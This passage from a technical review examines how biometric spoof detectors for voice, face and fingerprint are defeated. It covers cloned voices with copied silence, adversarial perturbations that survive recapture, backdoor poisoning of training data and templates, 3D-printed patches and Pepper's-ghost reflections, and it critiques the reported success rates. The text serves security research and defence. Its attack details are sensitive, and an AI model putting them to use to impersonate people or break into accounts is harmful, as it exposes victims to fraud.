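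They tested the method on 14 detectors with 474 fakes, chosen for quality from a few thousand they listened to. The detectors accepted roughly 2% to 4% of the plain fakes. After processing, acceptance ranged from 11.6% for a detector built on wav2vec 2.0 to 65.8% for the weakest. Copying genuine silence onto the start and end of the recording alone raised one detector's acceptance from 2.3% to 15.6%. The words and voice were still artificial, so that detector had been relying on silence that an attacker could easily replace.

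The paper's headline figure is a success rate of up to 99% within six attempts against a complete system, including a check that the caller spoke the right words. Kassis and Hengartner calculated it from single attempts. They multiplied the share of fakes that passed both the recogniser and the spoof detector by 0.86 for the word check to get P, then worked out the chance of at least one success in n attempts as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For the weakest pairing, P is about 57%, which gives 99% after six attempts. The strongest pairing in their results comes out at just under 10%.

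The formula assumes that attempts are independent. The paper defends this assumption by pointing to the variety of generators and recordings an attacker could use. However, a detector that rejects one clone of a voice may well reject the next, in which case the figure after six attempts would be between 57% and 99%.

They allow only a few attempts because a bank would lock the account. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) allows up to 100 with each of three ways of altering the sound. The attack clones the victim's voice from as little as ten seconds of audio, then removes or fills in some of the quietest parts of the sound, where a listener is unlikely to notice. It submits the result, uses the system's answer to choose the next variation, and stops at the first success.

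On the ASVspoof data, the attack got past one recogniser combined with RawPC-Darts, the hardest to fool of three spoof detectors, 82% of the time. With a different recogniser and the same detector, it succeeded 30% of the time. On a second dataset, the two rates were 92.5% and 66.5%. Kamel and colleagues explain the gap much as Panariello and colleagues explained theirs, saying that changes strong enough to fool RawPC-Darts also damage the voice match. None of the three detectors was self-supervised, the type that has held up best elsewhere. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) also lists lower effectiveness against wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised model, as a limit of a signal-processing attack from 2023.

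An attack that may need 300 login attempts would trigger the lockout rule that Kassis and Hengartner treat as basic. It might still work against a service that counts failed logins poorly, or for an attacker who owns a copy of the product and can practise on his own account.

### Fingerprints, and training against the attack

Fingerprint scanners have spoof detectors too, often neural networks that learn from images of live fingers and of fakes made from gelatine, latex or wood glue. *Adversarial attacks on fingerprint liveness detection* (2020) reports white-box and black-box attacks on three such networks, one of which it describes as the best known at the time. With access to a network, the researchers could find a perturbation that made it classify almost any fake as live. For the black-box attacks, they trained substitute networks and sometimes attacked several together, because an image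 that fools several networks is more likely to fool an unseen one. Rotating or resizing an image often undid the perturbation's effect, so they added random noise and a small random rotation at each step of the search to keep the result from depending on exact alignment.

Marrone and Sansone (2021), in *On the transferability of adversarial perturbation attacks against fingerprint based authentication systems*, tested whether adversarial perturbations crafted on a substitute detector transfer to a target the attacker knows nothing about. They also examined the effect on the whole authentication system, and whether the scanner and the material of the fake made a difference.

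The obvious defence is to train the detector on such images. Galli, Gravina and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial liveness detector*, do this for fingerprints by adding perturbed images to the training data in repeated rounds. A related study, *Fingerprint Presentation Attacks*, presents a new attack that starts from perturbed images and a detector trained on perturbed images. Covering parts of the image in turn showed that detectors trained this way rely mostly on the inner region of the print and give little weight to the border and background. In the toy detector, this corresponds to training having reduced the weight on n.

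Kilany and Mahfouz note that adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training, because the developer has to compute new attacks along the way, and that the model stays vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Adversarial training also often lowers ordinary accuracy, which in a spoof detector would mean rejecting more genuine users, accepting more plain fakes, or both. For a bank with 100,000 genuine logins a day, a rise of one percentage point in BPCER means rejecting 1,000 more of them daily.

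Kassis and Hengartner found a similar loss of accuracy with a different defence. Because detectors rely on silence, a developer could remove it from a recording before the detector processes it. When they tried this on a model designed to work without silence, the EER was 24.3% even without an attack. They suspect that their tool for removing silence was more aggressive than the one the model's designers used. Discarding the higher frequencies reduced accuracy much less, with an EER of 2.1%. That detector accepted only 0.6% of plain fakes, but their attack still succeeded 11.2% of the time.

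### Corrupting what the detector learns from

All of these attacks leave the trained detector unchanged. An attacker with access to the training data can instead plant a backdoor, so that the detector works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen.

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, planted a backdoor in face spoof detectors. The attacker picks one spoof as the trigger, such as a recording of a particular face on a phone screen, and uses a neural network to hide the trigger's features in live faces from the training set. The network is trained to make each altered picture look like the original live face, while a face recogniser extracts features from it that are close to the trigger's and far from the original's. The attacker replaces the originals with the altered pictures, still labelled "live", and the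 detector learns to associate the hidden features with live faces. The attack is hard to spot by inspecting the training set because the number of images is unchanged, the labels are correct and the alterations are hard to see.

They tested two detectors on two public datasets, and for each dataset they took the trigger from the other one. The table lists the combinations they summarise for their own method. The success rate is the share of trigger images that the poisoned detector classified as live.

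| Detector and test | Poisoning rate | ACER before | ACER after | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, trained on prints and tested on screens | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet, varied poses and expressions | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| PatchNet, unfamiliar cameras | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues say the ACER barely changed in the first case, but in their table it rises by half. A developer could well notice that, although the detector was poor to begin with. The second row is more worrying because ordinary testing would reveal nothing. Even there, the attacker had to replace images at a rate of 60%. A company that supplies the training data, or an employee who prepares it, might have that much influence, but someone who slips a few pictures into a public dataset has far less.

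It is also unclear what the detector learned. The hiding network targets features that a face recogniser extracts, and a recogniser gives similar scores to a person and a photo of that person. The hidden signal may therefore describe the face in the trigger more than the fact that it appeared on a screen. The success rates count only the trigger images, so they do not show whether the detector would accept a different spoof of the same person, or the same kind of spoof showing someone else.

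An attacker can also poison a self-updating template instead of the training data, as in the example from Biggio and colleagues. Some phones update templates to keep up as the owner ages or grows her hair. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, in *Biometric Backdoors*, describe an attacker who uses this to move the template towards his own face. In an invented example, a recogniser accepts any sample whose template is within an angle of 40° of a stored one, and the attacker's face lies 90° from the victim's. He first presents an altered face at 35°, which the phone accepts and stores. A second at 70° is only 35° from the first, so the phone stores that too. His bare face is now 20° from a stored sample and unlocks the phone. The victim notices nothing because her own samples are still stored.

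An attacker who knew the network and had one picture of the victim succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten presentations. Without access to the network, the attack succeeded in about 15% of cases. The proposed defence uses the fact that the attacker's samples all move the template in the same direction, while changes in the owner's lighting and hairstyle should not keep moving it the same way. It caught over 99% of attacks after two samples, with an EER of 7% to 14% when tested against natural changes in the owner's appearance.

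### When a genuine picture would do

Lovisotto and colleagues assume that their attacker can only stand in front of the camera. They argue that an attacker who could send files past it would control the input perfectly and wouldn't need poisoning. The same objection applies to most perturbations against spoof detectors. An attacker who can send files could submit an ordinary photograph of the victim, which has no traces of paper, screen or mask for the detector to find. In the toy detector, the photograph would have v = 0 and pass with no added pattern, so the attacker would not need to disguise a picture of a print.

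*Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* raises a version of this problem for fingerprints. It notes that digital attacks have seemed unrealistic to the field because they require access to the communication channel. An attacker with that access would still need a good image of the victim's live finger, which people do not post online. If the attacker had only an image of a fake finger, perturbing it could be worth the effort.

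The objection is weakest where the system asks for something of which no genuine recording exists. Kassis and Hengartner assume that the bank asks the caller to repeat a random phrase. The attacker has to synthesise it on the spot, and the spoof detector is designed to detect the traces that synthesis leaves. A request to turn one's head could have a similar effect for faces. More generally, some operators run a detector on all input, however it arrives, to catch deepfakes, so an attacker who injects a deepfake has a reason to disguise it.

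An attacker can submit a fake recording more easily to a call centre than to a banking app. To attack an app, Kassis and Hengartner's attacker needs the victim's PIN and a phone with the manufacturer's restrictions removed, so that he can bypass the microphone. Kamel and colleagues object that the security in financial apps blocks such phones, though Kassis and Hengartner had already argued that attackers can often evade these checks. A call centre has no such barrier, because the bank does not control the caller's microphone and a computer can place the call. In Kassis and Hengartner's tests over a real telephone network, the processed fakes got past the wav2vec 2.0 detector 6% of the time, compared with 1.5% for plain fakes, and past seven other detectors between 22% and 57% of the time.

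An attacker with a copy of the spoof detector can also design a physical artefact digitally. He can search on his computer for an image that fools the detector, where each step takes almost no effort, and make only the final version. In *Fingerprint Adversarial Presentation Attack in the Physical Domain*, Casula, Orrù and colleagues (2021) printed perturbed fingerprint images and presented them to a real scanner. A single presentation got past the spoof detector about 28% of the time, and an attacker allowed ten presentations almost always succeeded.

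## Physical experiments with optimised artefacts

A perturbed fingerprint or face image that fools a model as a digital file must still fool the model after a real sensor has recorded it. Images that fool a spoof detector almost every time as files have mostly failed after recapture, unless the attacker planned for recapture.

### Why the traces come back

An attacker might show the login camera a picture of the victim on a screen. The camera records the face along with traces of the screen, such as distorted colours and reflected light, and the spoof detector rejects the image because of them. The attacker could compute a perturbation that cancels these traces, but he cannot send the corrected file to the detector. He has to show it on a screen, and recording it adds new traces.

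Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, explain why this double recapture makes spoof detectors harder to attack than other image classifiers. Printing and photographing a pattern meant to fool a road-sign classifier will distort the pattern, but the classifier has never learned to treat traces of printing as evidence. A spoof detector has, so the attacker must cancel the traces already in his picture and compensate in advance for those that the second recapture will add.

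Recapture also weakens the perturbation. If it halves the strength of the toy detector's pattern printed at n = 0.25, the print scores 0.55 instead of 0.3 and the detector rejects it.

The attacker also has to start from a picture that contains the traces of a screen, as the victim's phone would record them. The file of an ordinary photo of the victim already passes as live, so the gradient gives little information about how to hide a screen. Because the attacker cannot read images out of the victim's phone, Zhang and colleagues assume that he gets a phone of the same model and photographs the screen himself.

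### Averaging over simulated recaptures

Perturbations computed for a single image tend to be fragile. Many searches stop close to the point where the detector's output changes, so a slight change of angle or brightness can change it back. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this digitally with several existing black-box attacks in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*. One attack, SignOpt, altered every spoof image so that it fooled the detector, but only about 3% of the altered images still did so after random changes in lighting, position and sharpness.

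The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced to make 3D-printed objects that fooled an image classifier from many distances and angles. The attacker searches for the perturbation that works best on average over many simulated recaptures, rather than on one image. In the invented example below, a detector gives each recaptured image a spoof score and rejects any that score 0.5 or above.

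| Simulated recapture | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Slightly tilted | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Darker | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Blurred | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.35 |

A search that used only the straight-on image would choose pattern A, which gets past the detector in one case out of four, while one that used the average would choose pattern B, which gets past it in all four.

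Zhang and colleagues add two constraints, so that the system still finds a face in the picture and matches it to the victim:

minimise E_r[L(S(r(x + δ)), live)] + λ‖δ‖ over δ

subject to D(r(x + δ)) = face and R(r(x + δ)) = victim

Here x is the attacker's recaptured picture of the victim, δ is the perturbation, and r is a randomly chosen simulated recapture. S, D and R are the spoof detector, the face detector and the recogniser. E_r is the average over the simulated recaptures, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large perturbations. Since every simulated recapture is a calculation on the image, the attacker can compute a gradient for each one and follow the average gradient.

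The team averaged over 2,000 distorted versions of each image, varying the rotation, scale, position, perspective, brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. These changes only roughly approximate what a screen does to a photograph. For instance, they include colour shifts but not the fine pattern that a screen's pixel grid can leave.

The team also found that they did not need to enforce the two constraints during the search, so they limited only the total distortion. A perturbation aimed at one model usually has little effect on models trained for a different task, so the recogniser was likely to keep matching the face if the picture stayed reasonably intact. The Malafide filters for fake voices relied on the same idea.

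### From the file to the camera

Zhang and colleagues built a complete login system with a face detector, a recogniser and a spoof detector. The spoof detector came last and examined only the face region, so the perturbation had to lie on the face, where it could stop the recogniser from making a match. They started the spoof detector from a network that others had trained on general photographs, and retrained part of it with about 30,000 pictures of faces on a screen and 13,000 frames from genuine videos. It correctly classified 93% of images of people it had not seen in training.

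They then made 160 spoof images of nine people and checked that the detector rejected all of them when they were shown unaltered on a screen. For comparison, they attacked the same images with five standard gradient methods, including the fast gradient sign method, at two strengths. An attack succeeded digitally if the altered file fooled the spoof detector, and physically if the image on the screen got through all three stages and the system recognised it as the victim.

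| Attack | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard methods, stronger perturbation | 77% to 100% | 27% to 42% |
| Five standard methods, weaker perturbation | 86% to 100% | 9% to 28% |
| Averaged over recaptures, stronger perturbation | 100% | 82.5% |
| Averaged over recaptures, weaker perturbation | 100% | 75% |

Three of the standard methods succeeded with every file at both strengths, but only 14% to 42% of the time in front of the camera. A researcher could not have distinguished these attacks from the much better one using the digital test alone.

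The averaged attack failed on few images, mostly at the spoof detector. With the stronger perturbation, 28 of the 160 images failed, 26 at the spoof detector and two at the recogniser. With the weaker one, 38 of the 40 failures were at the spoof detector. The face detector found every face. The perturbation therefore did little harm to the match, as the team had expected. However, the recogniser only had to pick the victim from a small group of enrolled people, and a system that compares the face with one template at a strict threshold might have rejected more of the images.

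These perturbations were clearly visible. Judging by the distortion that Zhang and colleagues report, the stronger one changed a typical pixel value by roughly 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the weaker one by about 15. Some images also showed a slight mismatch where the altered face met the rest of the picture. When the researchers corrected this by hand in 100 images, 80% still got through, so a developer could not rely on the mismatch to catch the attack.

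### Three attempts

Login systems usually allow a few tries, so the team also calculated each victim's risk if the attacker could make three. For a victim with N images, of which F failed, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen images succeeds is

1 − [F(F − 1)(F − 2)] / [N(N − 1)(N − 2)]

For the hardest person to impersonate, 12 of 20 images failed with the stronger perturbation. The chance that three different images all fail is 12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18, or 19.3%, so an attacker with three attempts succeeds 80.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt. Across the nine people, the average success rate over three attempts was 97.0% with the stronger perturbation and 95.8% with the weaker one.

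The formula assumes that an image that worked once will always work. If only two of a victim's 20 images failed, any three different images must include one that worked, so the calculated risk is exactly 100%. In practice, the same image may pass at one angle and fail at another. Correcting for this would make little difference for easy victims, since three independent attempts, each with a 90% chance of success, would still succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. For harder victims, the outcomes of the attempts may also be correlated, as with repeated clones of one voice.

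It is also unclear what makes someone hard to impersonate. With the weaker perturbation, the hardest person to impersonate had only five failures in 20 images. Another person had no failures with the stronger perturbation and ten with the weaker one. Nine people are too few to explain such differences.

A more important limit is that the researchers trained the detector and carried out the attack in the same laboratory setting. Training on pictures of a screen taken in that setting should have helped the detector, but the attacker gained more from having the detector to optimise against and the same model of camera. The experiment shows that training on a particular kind of recapture does not protect a detector from someone who knows the detector and can simulate that recapture. It does not show how well the images would work against a detector the attacker did not have. The team also did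 not test printed images or video, and listed both as future work.

### A network that learns to recapture

Zhang and colleagues chose their distortions by hand, whereas Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues (2023), in *AdvGen*, trained a network to imitate such distortions. In their simulator, one network turns a live picture into a simulated print or screen image and another turns it back. Training penalises the simulator if a picture that goes through both networks comes back changed, and also if a face recogniser detects that the person's identity has changed on the way.

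In the second stage, a network from earlier work on spoof detection splits each simulated spoof into a live face and the noise added by recapture. A generator then learns to produce a perturbation for any new face. Its training loss has four terms, for the recapture noise, geometric distortion, the similarity between the altered and original faces, and whether another network can distinguish the altered picture from a real one. After training, the generator produces the perturbation directly, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran a new search for each image.

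The published mathematics is less clear than the idea. Patnaik and colleagues present an objective that averages the spoof detector's loss over recaptures, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the formula adds the perturbation after the recapture, t(x) + δ. A real camera would distort the perturbation too, so r(x + δ) would be more accurate. None of the four training terms contains the spoof detector's output. That output may enter through the fast gradient sign method, which they say they apply repeatedly on top of the generator, but they give few details.

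The attack was used to alter 300 images from OULU-NPU, a public database of live and spoofed face videos recorded on phones. The altered images were then printed or displayed and presented to spoof detectors. Against one detector, CDCN, the attack succeeded with every digital file and in 81.02% of physical presentations. Six standard attacks succeeded 75% to 100% of the time digitally, but only 23% to 41% physically.

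AdvGen succeeded 75% to 85% of the time against ten published detectors. The team also tested attacks that others had designed for physical use. Expectation over transformation alone succeeded 48% to 58% of the time, and the best rival succeeded 60% to 69% of the time. AdvGen did best against the detector from the earlier work that supplied its noise-splitting network, but this may not mean much, because the rival attacks also did best against that detector.

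The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 82.01%, but its tables give 81.02% for CDCN and a maximum of 84.67% across the ten detectors. The paper names four databases, but its tables report success rates only for OULU-NPU. It also gives no rate for the same faces printed without a perturbation, so some of the 81% might come from the detectors' trouble with an unfamiliar printer or screen.

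The success rate also measures only how often the spoof detector classified attacks as real, which makes it close to an APCER. The 82.5% that Zhang and colleagues report is closer to an IAPAR, because their images also had to match the victim. The two numbers are almost the same but not directly comparable. Patnaik and colleagues did train the generator to preserve identity, and they report that a version trained without the identity term failed the identity check. However, they do not report how many of the successful prints the recogniser matched to the right person.

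### Changing the light instead of the picture

AdvColor, an attack by Cao and colleagues, leaves the victim's printed photo unaltered and searches for a colour of light to shine on it that makes the spoof detector accept it. A colour is only three numbers, so the search does not need a gradient. It tries a group of colours and moves the group towards those that work best, using only the detector's decision, live or spoof. To prepare for the real camera, the researchers averaged over simulated changes in lighting and position. They also added a penalty for poor image quality, because their system rejected unclear pictures before matching them.

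On a computer, the search needed an average of 34 queries per image when the attacker ignored later distortions and targeted only the spoof detector. With the distortions and the quality penalty, it needed about 24,000, and 87% of the randomly distorted versions then fooled the detector. An attacker could not make 24,000 attempts at a real login, so he needs his own copy of the model. But he might not need to repeat the search for every victim, because three colours worked for many faces. These got past the detector 77% to 95% of the time with the camera facing the print, and 42% to 60% with the camera at an angle.

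In the paper's main physical test, the detector accepted 7% of plain prints under normal light and 96% under the computed light with the best arrangement of lamp and camera. The paper reports a success rate of 88% for the whole system, which it defines as the share of correct matches among pictures that had passed the spoof detector and the quality check. If so, the success rate across all attempts would be about 84% or lower.

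Two commercial spoof detectors were much harder to fool. Cao and colleagues submitted 500 photographs of prints under randomly chosen colours, and the detectors accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. The researchers could not make enough queries to compute colours for these products, so the test does not show how well optimised colours would have worked. They also describe safeguards outside the detector model. A service may require the area around the face to be in the picture, which reveals the edges of the paper, and one of the two products was very sensitive to unusual lighting. They considered getting past these checks beyond the scope of their work, but the checks are part of the protection for a bank that uses such a product.

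They also tried to make the detector more robust by retraining it under whatever colour of light fooled it most. The retrained detector misclassified 19% of coloured images, compared with 40% to 58% for eight existing defences, but it became worse at separating ordinary live faces from spoofs. When they repeated their search against the retrained detector, the attack took more queries but still succeeded on 85% of images. The 19% error rate therefore applies only to an attacker who has not adapted to the defence.

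### Wearing the pattern

In the attacks described so far, a picture of the victim gets past the recogniser, and the perturbation or light is meant to get past the spoof detector. An attacker can also present his own face while wearing a pattern that makes the recogniser identify him as someone else. The camera then records mostly a live person, so a spoof detector that checks for a pulse or a three-dimensional head may find both.

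In the best-known example, from 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed a computed pattern on spectacle frames. According to Zhang and colleagues, Sharif's team collected a set of portrait photos, applied the kinds of shift and tilt that occur in recapture, and searched for one pattern that would fool the recogniser on all of them. This was an early form of averaging over transformations, and it showed that a pattern could keep working on a real face in front of a camera.

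Later researchers put computed patterns on hats, stickers and face masks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes a mask by Zolfi and colleagues with a single pattern meant to hide the identity of anyone who wears it. In a test with thirty people, the recogniser's accuracy fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with a paper version and to 4.61% with a fabric one.

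An attacker can also project the pattern onto his face, an approach that dates from about 2020. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (July 2026) counts projected patches as presentation attack instruments alongside adversarial glasses. Kilany and Mahfouz cite ProjAttacker, a configurable projector-based attack. Projection leaves nothing on the skin for a guard to find, but it requires a projector aimed at the attacker's face while he stands at the camera.

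Most of these experiments did not test whether a system with a spoof detector would accept the pattern, which is the main question for impersonation. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares seven earlier attacks that used wearable patterns, only one of which had faced a commercial spoof defence. The number of physical tests ranged from three to thirty, with ten for Sharif and colleagues' spectacles. Yang and colleagues also show that a flat patch stands out in depth and infrared images, even when nothing looks odd in an ordinary camera image.

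### Masks with an optimised shape

Yang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by giving the pattern the shape of a face. They computed a raised, coloured patch that covers the eyes and nose, printed it in three dimensions and attached it to the attacker's face. The search adjusts both shape and colour to solve

maximise cos(f(x*), f(y))

where f turns an image into a template, y is a photo of the victim, and x* is the attacker's photo with a computer rendering of the patch in place. The spoof detector does not appear in the formula. The researchers relied on the patch's realistic shape and appearance to get past it. The patch is an optimised artefact from the recogniser's side and an ordinary three-dimensional mask from the spoof detector's side.

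Yang and colleagues had no access to the commercial recognisers they wanted to fool, so they needed a patch that was computed on a substitute model but also worked on other recognisers. A detailed patch has more than 35,000 points, and if the search can move each one freely, it tends to find shapes that fool only the model used in the search. They therefore used a statistical model that describes a whole face with 224 numbers for identity, expression and colouring, so that every shape the search can reach is roughly a plausible face. In digital tests with one particular substitute model, this version fooled a commercial recogniser in 87% of 400 pairs of attacker and victim, compared with 75% when the points moved freely and 36% for a flat pattern computed with expectation over transformation.

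The search's starting point mattered just as much. The patch fooled the commercial recogniser 45% of the time when the search started from random shape and colour, and 85% of the time when it started from the victim's own features in the attacker's pose. Much of the patch's success may therefore come from looking like the victim around the eyes and nose. The paper's tables include no control with an unoptimised print of those features, so they do not show how much the search improved on an ordinary partial mask.

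The researchers made physical patches for 50 pairs of attacker and victim. On three commercial recognisers, average similarity scores rose from 9–24 to 75–84 out of 100. Four commercial spoof detectors accepted 41 to 48 of the 50 attacks. These rates are high for black-box attacks, especially since the researchers had not optimised the patches against the detectors.

Complete systems resisted attacks better. Yang and colleagues tested two phones and two access control systems, all with depth cameras, and the access control systems also had infrared cameras. One device accepted 23 of 50 attacks, and the other three accepted six, seven and three out of ten. The figures for those three are rough because there were so few trials; three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

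According to the detailed scores for the device with 50 trials, the face matched the victim closely enough in 33 trials, and the device also accepted 23 of those as live. The spoof check therefore stopped ten of the 33, or 30%, compared with 4% to 18% for the four commercial detectors. The extra sensors might explain the difference. The other 17 attacks failed because the printed patch, though optimised, did not produce a close enough match.

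*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, a 2022 study by an overlapping group, applied a similar approach to 3D-printed glasses. It presents the glasses as having an advantage against a commercial liveness service, because changing the colours of a three-dimensional object hardly changes the face's depth map. The flat patterned print in the toy example lacked this advantage.

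None of these face attacks fully optimises a single object against both the spoof detector and the recogniser. Zhang and colleagues formulated a joint problem but attacked only the spoof detector in practice. AdvGen includes a recogniser in its training, but only to limit changes to a face that already matches. Yang and colleagues attacked only the recogniser. Combining both aims is harder because a change that helps fool one model may make the other harder to fool, as happened with the fake voices. An attacker who can start from a good picture or shape of the victim also has less need to combine them.

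### Fake fingers that keep their ridges

Fingerprints allow less room for a perturbation. Most recognisers compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and a change that moves or erases them ruins the match. The spoof also has to be cast from a print, and casting can destroy fine detail. *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* reports that a stronger and wider perturbation is more likely to survive casting but also more likely to damage the minutiae.

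Casula and colleagues did not yet allow for this in their 2021 experiment, in which they cast latex fingers from prints perturbed against a spoof detector they knew. Their success rates of about 28% with one presentation and nearly 100% with ten are roughly consistent, since ten independent presentations at 28% would have given 96%. They also reprinted the original spoof images without perturbation to measure how much of the improvement came from the printing itself. AdvGen's tables include no such control.

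The later study restricts the perturbation to the ridges and valleys of the print, because a cast finger cannot reproduce faint background noise. The attacker trains his own spoof detector and uses it to compute the changes, then casts the fake and presents it to a system whose detector, recogniser and scanner he may know nothing about. The researchers expect this to work across systems because any detector probably has to examine the ridges. They report a high chance that an unknown detector will accept the fake, and also tested complete systems to see whether the fake still matched the real finger's owner.

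*Fingerprint Presentation Attacks* bases its attack and its retrained detector on the same assumptions. This is a reasonable way to design a defence but a weak way to test it, because an attacker who makes different assumptions, for example about which parts of an image the detector uses, could still get past it.

### Newer detectors

The experiments described here date from 2016 to 2024, and spoof detectors have since improved on the standard databases. Khan (2026), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, reports that a small network using a single colour image reaches 100% accuracy on Replay-Mobile and 99.7% on OULU-NPU. Zhang and colleagues took their genuine faces from Replay-Mobile, and Patnaik and colleagues tested on OULU-NPU.

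A near-perfect score on ordinary spoofs is weak evidence that a detector will catch optimised ones. The ten detectors in the AdvGen study were among the best published at the time, and they accepted most of the altered images. Ibsen and colleagues also cite published tests in which spoof detectors made significantly more errors on attack types missing from their training data. Optimised artefacts are usually missing from that data, and an attacker can compute a new one for each new detector.

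Studies that test the 2019 and 2023 attacks against detectors from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Researchers have continued to invent new attacks, such as the optical illusion in *Ghost Attack* (2026), which got past three spoof detectors. These studies use different detectors, cameras and definitions of success, so comparing them can't show whether newer detectors are harder to fool with the older methods. A direct test would present the same altered images and their unaltered controls to an old detector and a new one, then repeat the test with the perturbation recomputed against the new detector.

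## Physical experiments with artefacts made without optimisation

The illusion in *Ghost Attack* requires neither a copy of a detector nor a gradient. It uses Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century theatre trick for making a spirit appear on stage. A sheet of glass stands at an angle between the camera and the attacker, and a tablet lying flat shows the victim's face. The camera records the victim's reflection in the glass superimposed on the attacker behind it.

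How much of each face it records depends on R, the share of light that the glass reflects:

recorded image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × victim's face

The researchers estimate R at about 9% for their glass. The tablet's picture therefore has to be about ten times as bright as the attacker's face for the two to contribute equally, and this was the highest ratio they tried. At lower ratios, the camera recorded more of the attacker than of the victim.

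### Laptop photos in place of living people

The experiment used photos of 100 people instead of live people behind glass. The researchers showed each person's photo on a laptop and filmed it with a phone, first without a reflection and then with reflections of increasing strength. The table gives the percentage of frames that three spoof detectors accepted as live.

| Spoof detector | No reflection | Full-strength reflection |
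|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25 | 94.50 |
| DeepFace | 95.00 | 89.25 |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75 | 79.50 |

The researchers' conclusion that the attack largely evades all three detectors is hard to accept given the middle column. Without the reflection, the detectors already accepted about nine in ten frames of a photo on a screen, one of the oldest kinds of spoof. Adding the reflection made almost no difference to one detector and led the other two to accept fewer frames. The experiment therefore can't show that the glass helps an attacker past a working spoof detector.

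The researchers had trained two of the three detectors themselves, on public databases that include printed photos and screen replays. The sharp laptop display and the phone's camera may have differed too much from the screens and cameras used to make those databases.

They filmed a laptop because others can repeat such a test more easily and research on human subjects is more complicated. They also argue that the results justify this choice, since the recognisers matched the plain laptop photos to the right people at high rates and the spoof detectors rejected few of them. The researchers therefore expect that living subjects would lead to the same conclusions. This argument is fair for the recognisers, which respond to a good photo much as they do to the person, but weak for the spoof detectors. A good detector would have rejected the laptop photos, so the low rejection rate may only mean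 that these detectors were poor.

The researchers strengthened the reflection by dimming the laptop. A living attacker can't dim his own face, so he would need a darker room or a brighter tablet. The researchers did not test cameras that measure depth directly.

### Matches to the wrong person

The researchers also ran five recognisers on about 8,500 frames from the same videos, in which the reflection ranges from absent to full strength. The table gives the percentage of frames matched to the person on the laptop, to the projected victim, and to a third person who appeared in neither picture. The first three numeric columns use a threshold set for an FMR of 5%, and the last uses 1%.

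| Recogniser | Person on laptop | Projected victim | Third person | Projected victim, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 37.3 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| AdaFace | 59.5 | 8.35 | 0.00 | 5.52 |
| buffalo_l | 61.9 | 9.30 | 0.00 | 7.26 |
| VGG-Face | 55.6 | 6.07 | 20.35 | 2.84 |
| ArcFace | 57.0 | 6.73 | 25.34 | 0.00 |

At an FMR of 5%, one stranger in twenty matches the victim without any attack. MagFace matched the projected victim far less often than that, and VGG-Face and ArcFace only slightly more often. The reflection had a clearer effect on AdaFace and buffalo_l, which still matched the victim several times more often than chance at the stricter threshold. This comparison is rough because the researchers set the thresholds using strangers from other databases.

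The paper's most striking figure is an IAPAR of 32.75% for ArcFace, but most of those matches were to a third person. At an FMR of 1%, ArcFace's IAPAR was 13.67%, and none of the matches were to the projected victim. Matching a third person does not help a thief unlock a stolen phone, but it could help an intruder at a door that compares each face with a whole list of staff, if he does not mind which employee the system identifies him as.

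The researchers also count a video as a breach if the recogniser accepts even one of its frames, which gives ArcFace 99 breaches out of 100 videos. Each video had about 85 frames, any of which could match by chance, and matches to third people also counted.

The reflection worked better for concealment. At the 5% setting, four of the five recognisers always matched the person on the laptop without the reflection, but did so in 56% to 62% of frames with it. For comparison, the researchers also blended pairs of faces with ordinary morphing software. The recognisers matched these blends to the intended victim 1% to 9% of the time, so the reflection was about as effective as simple digital morphing.

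They tested the recognisers and spoof detectors separately, and their tables do not give the share of frames that passed both, which is needed to calculate IAPAR as the standard defines it.

### Materials the detector has not seen

Two detectors trained on screen replays accepted photos shown on a new screen. This fits a long-standing problem with spoof detectors, which often learn to catch some artefacts but miss others. Fingerprint researchers have measured this most systematically, because they can copy the same finger in many materials and leave one out of training. *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Li and Ramachandra, 2023) reports that since 2015 the main fingerprint competitions have included test materials that were missing from the training data.

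Chugh and Jain (2018), in *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, used 5,743 images of genuine fingers and 4,912 images of fakes in twelve materials. They trained the same type of neural network twelve times, leaving out one material each time and testing the network on fakes made from it. They set the threshold so that the network rejected 0.2% of genuine fingers. The network caught 97.2% of fakes when its training data included every material, but an average of only 75.2% when the fakes were made from a material left out of training.

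That average covers a wide range. Networks tested on a material left out of their training caught 97.5% of fakes made of Dragon Skin, an elastic material, but only 58.4% of those made of Play-Doh, 55.4% of those printed on paper and 55.0% of those made of gelatin. An attacker using gelatin would therefore have succeeded 45% of the time.

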